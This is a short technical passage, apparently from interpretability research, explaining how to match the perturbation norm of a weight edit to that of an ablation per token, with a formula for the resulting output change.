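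A researcher could match the size of a weight edit in the same way as that of an ablation. If the edit replaces a weight matrix W with W′, it changes the layer's output for an input x by

$$\Delta = (W' - W)\,x$$

The perturbation norm is the length of Δ at each token. A random change to W can match the average norm, but its effect will be too large on some tokens and too small on others. The matching procedure for ablations avoids this by adding a random vector of the recorded norm at each layer and position.
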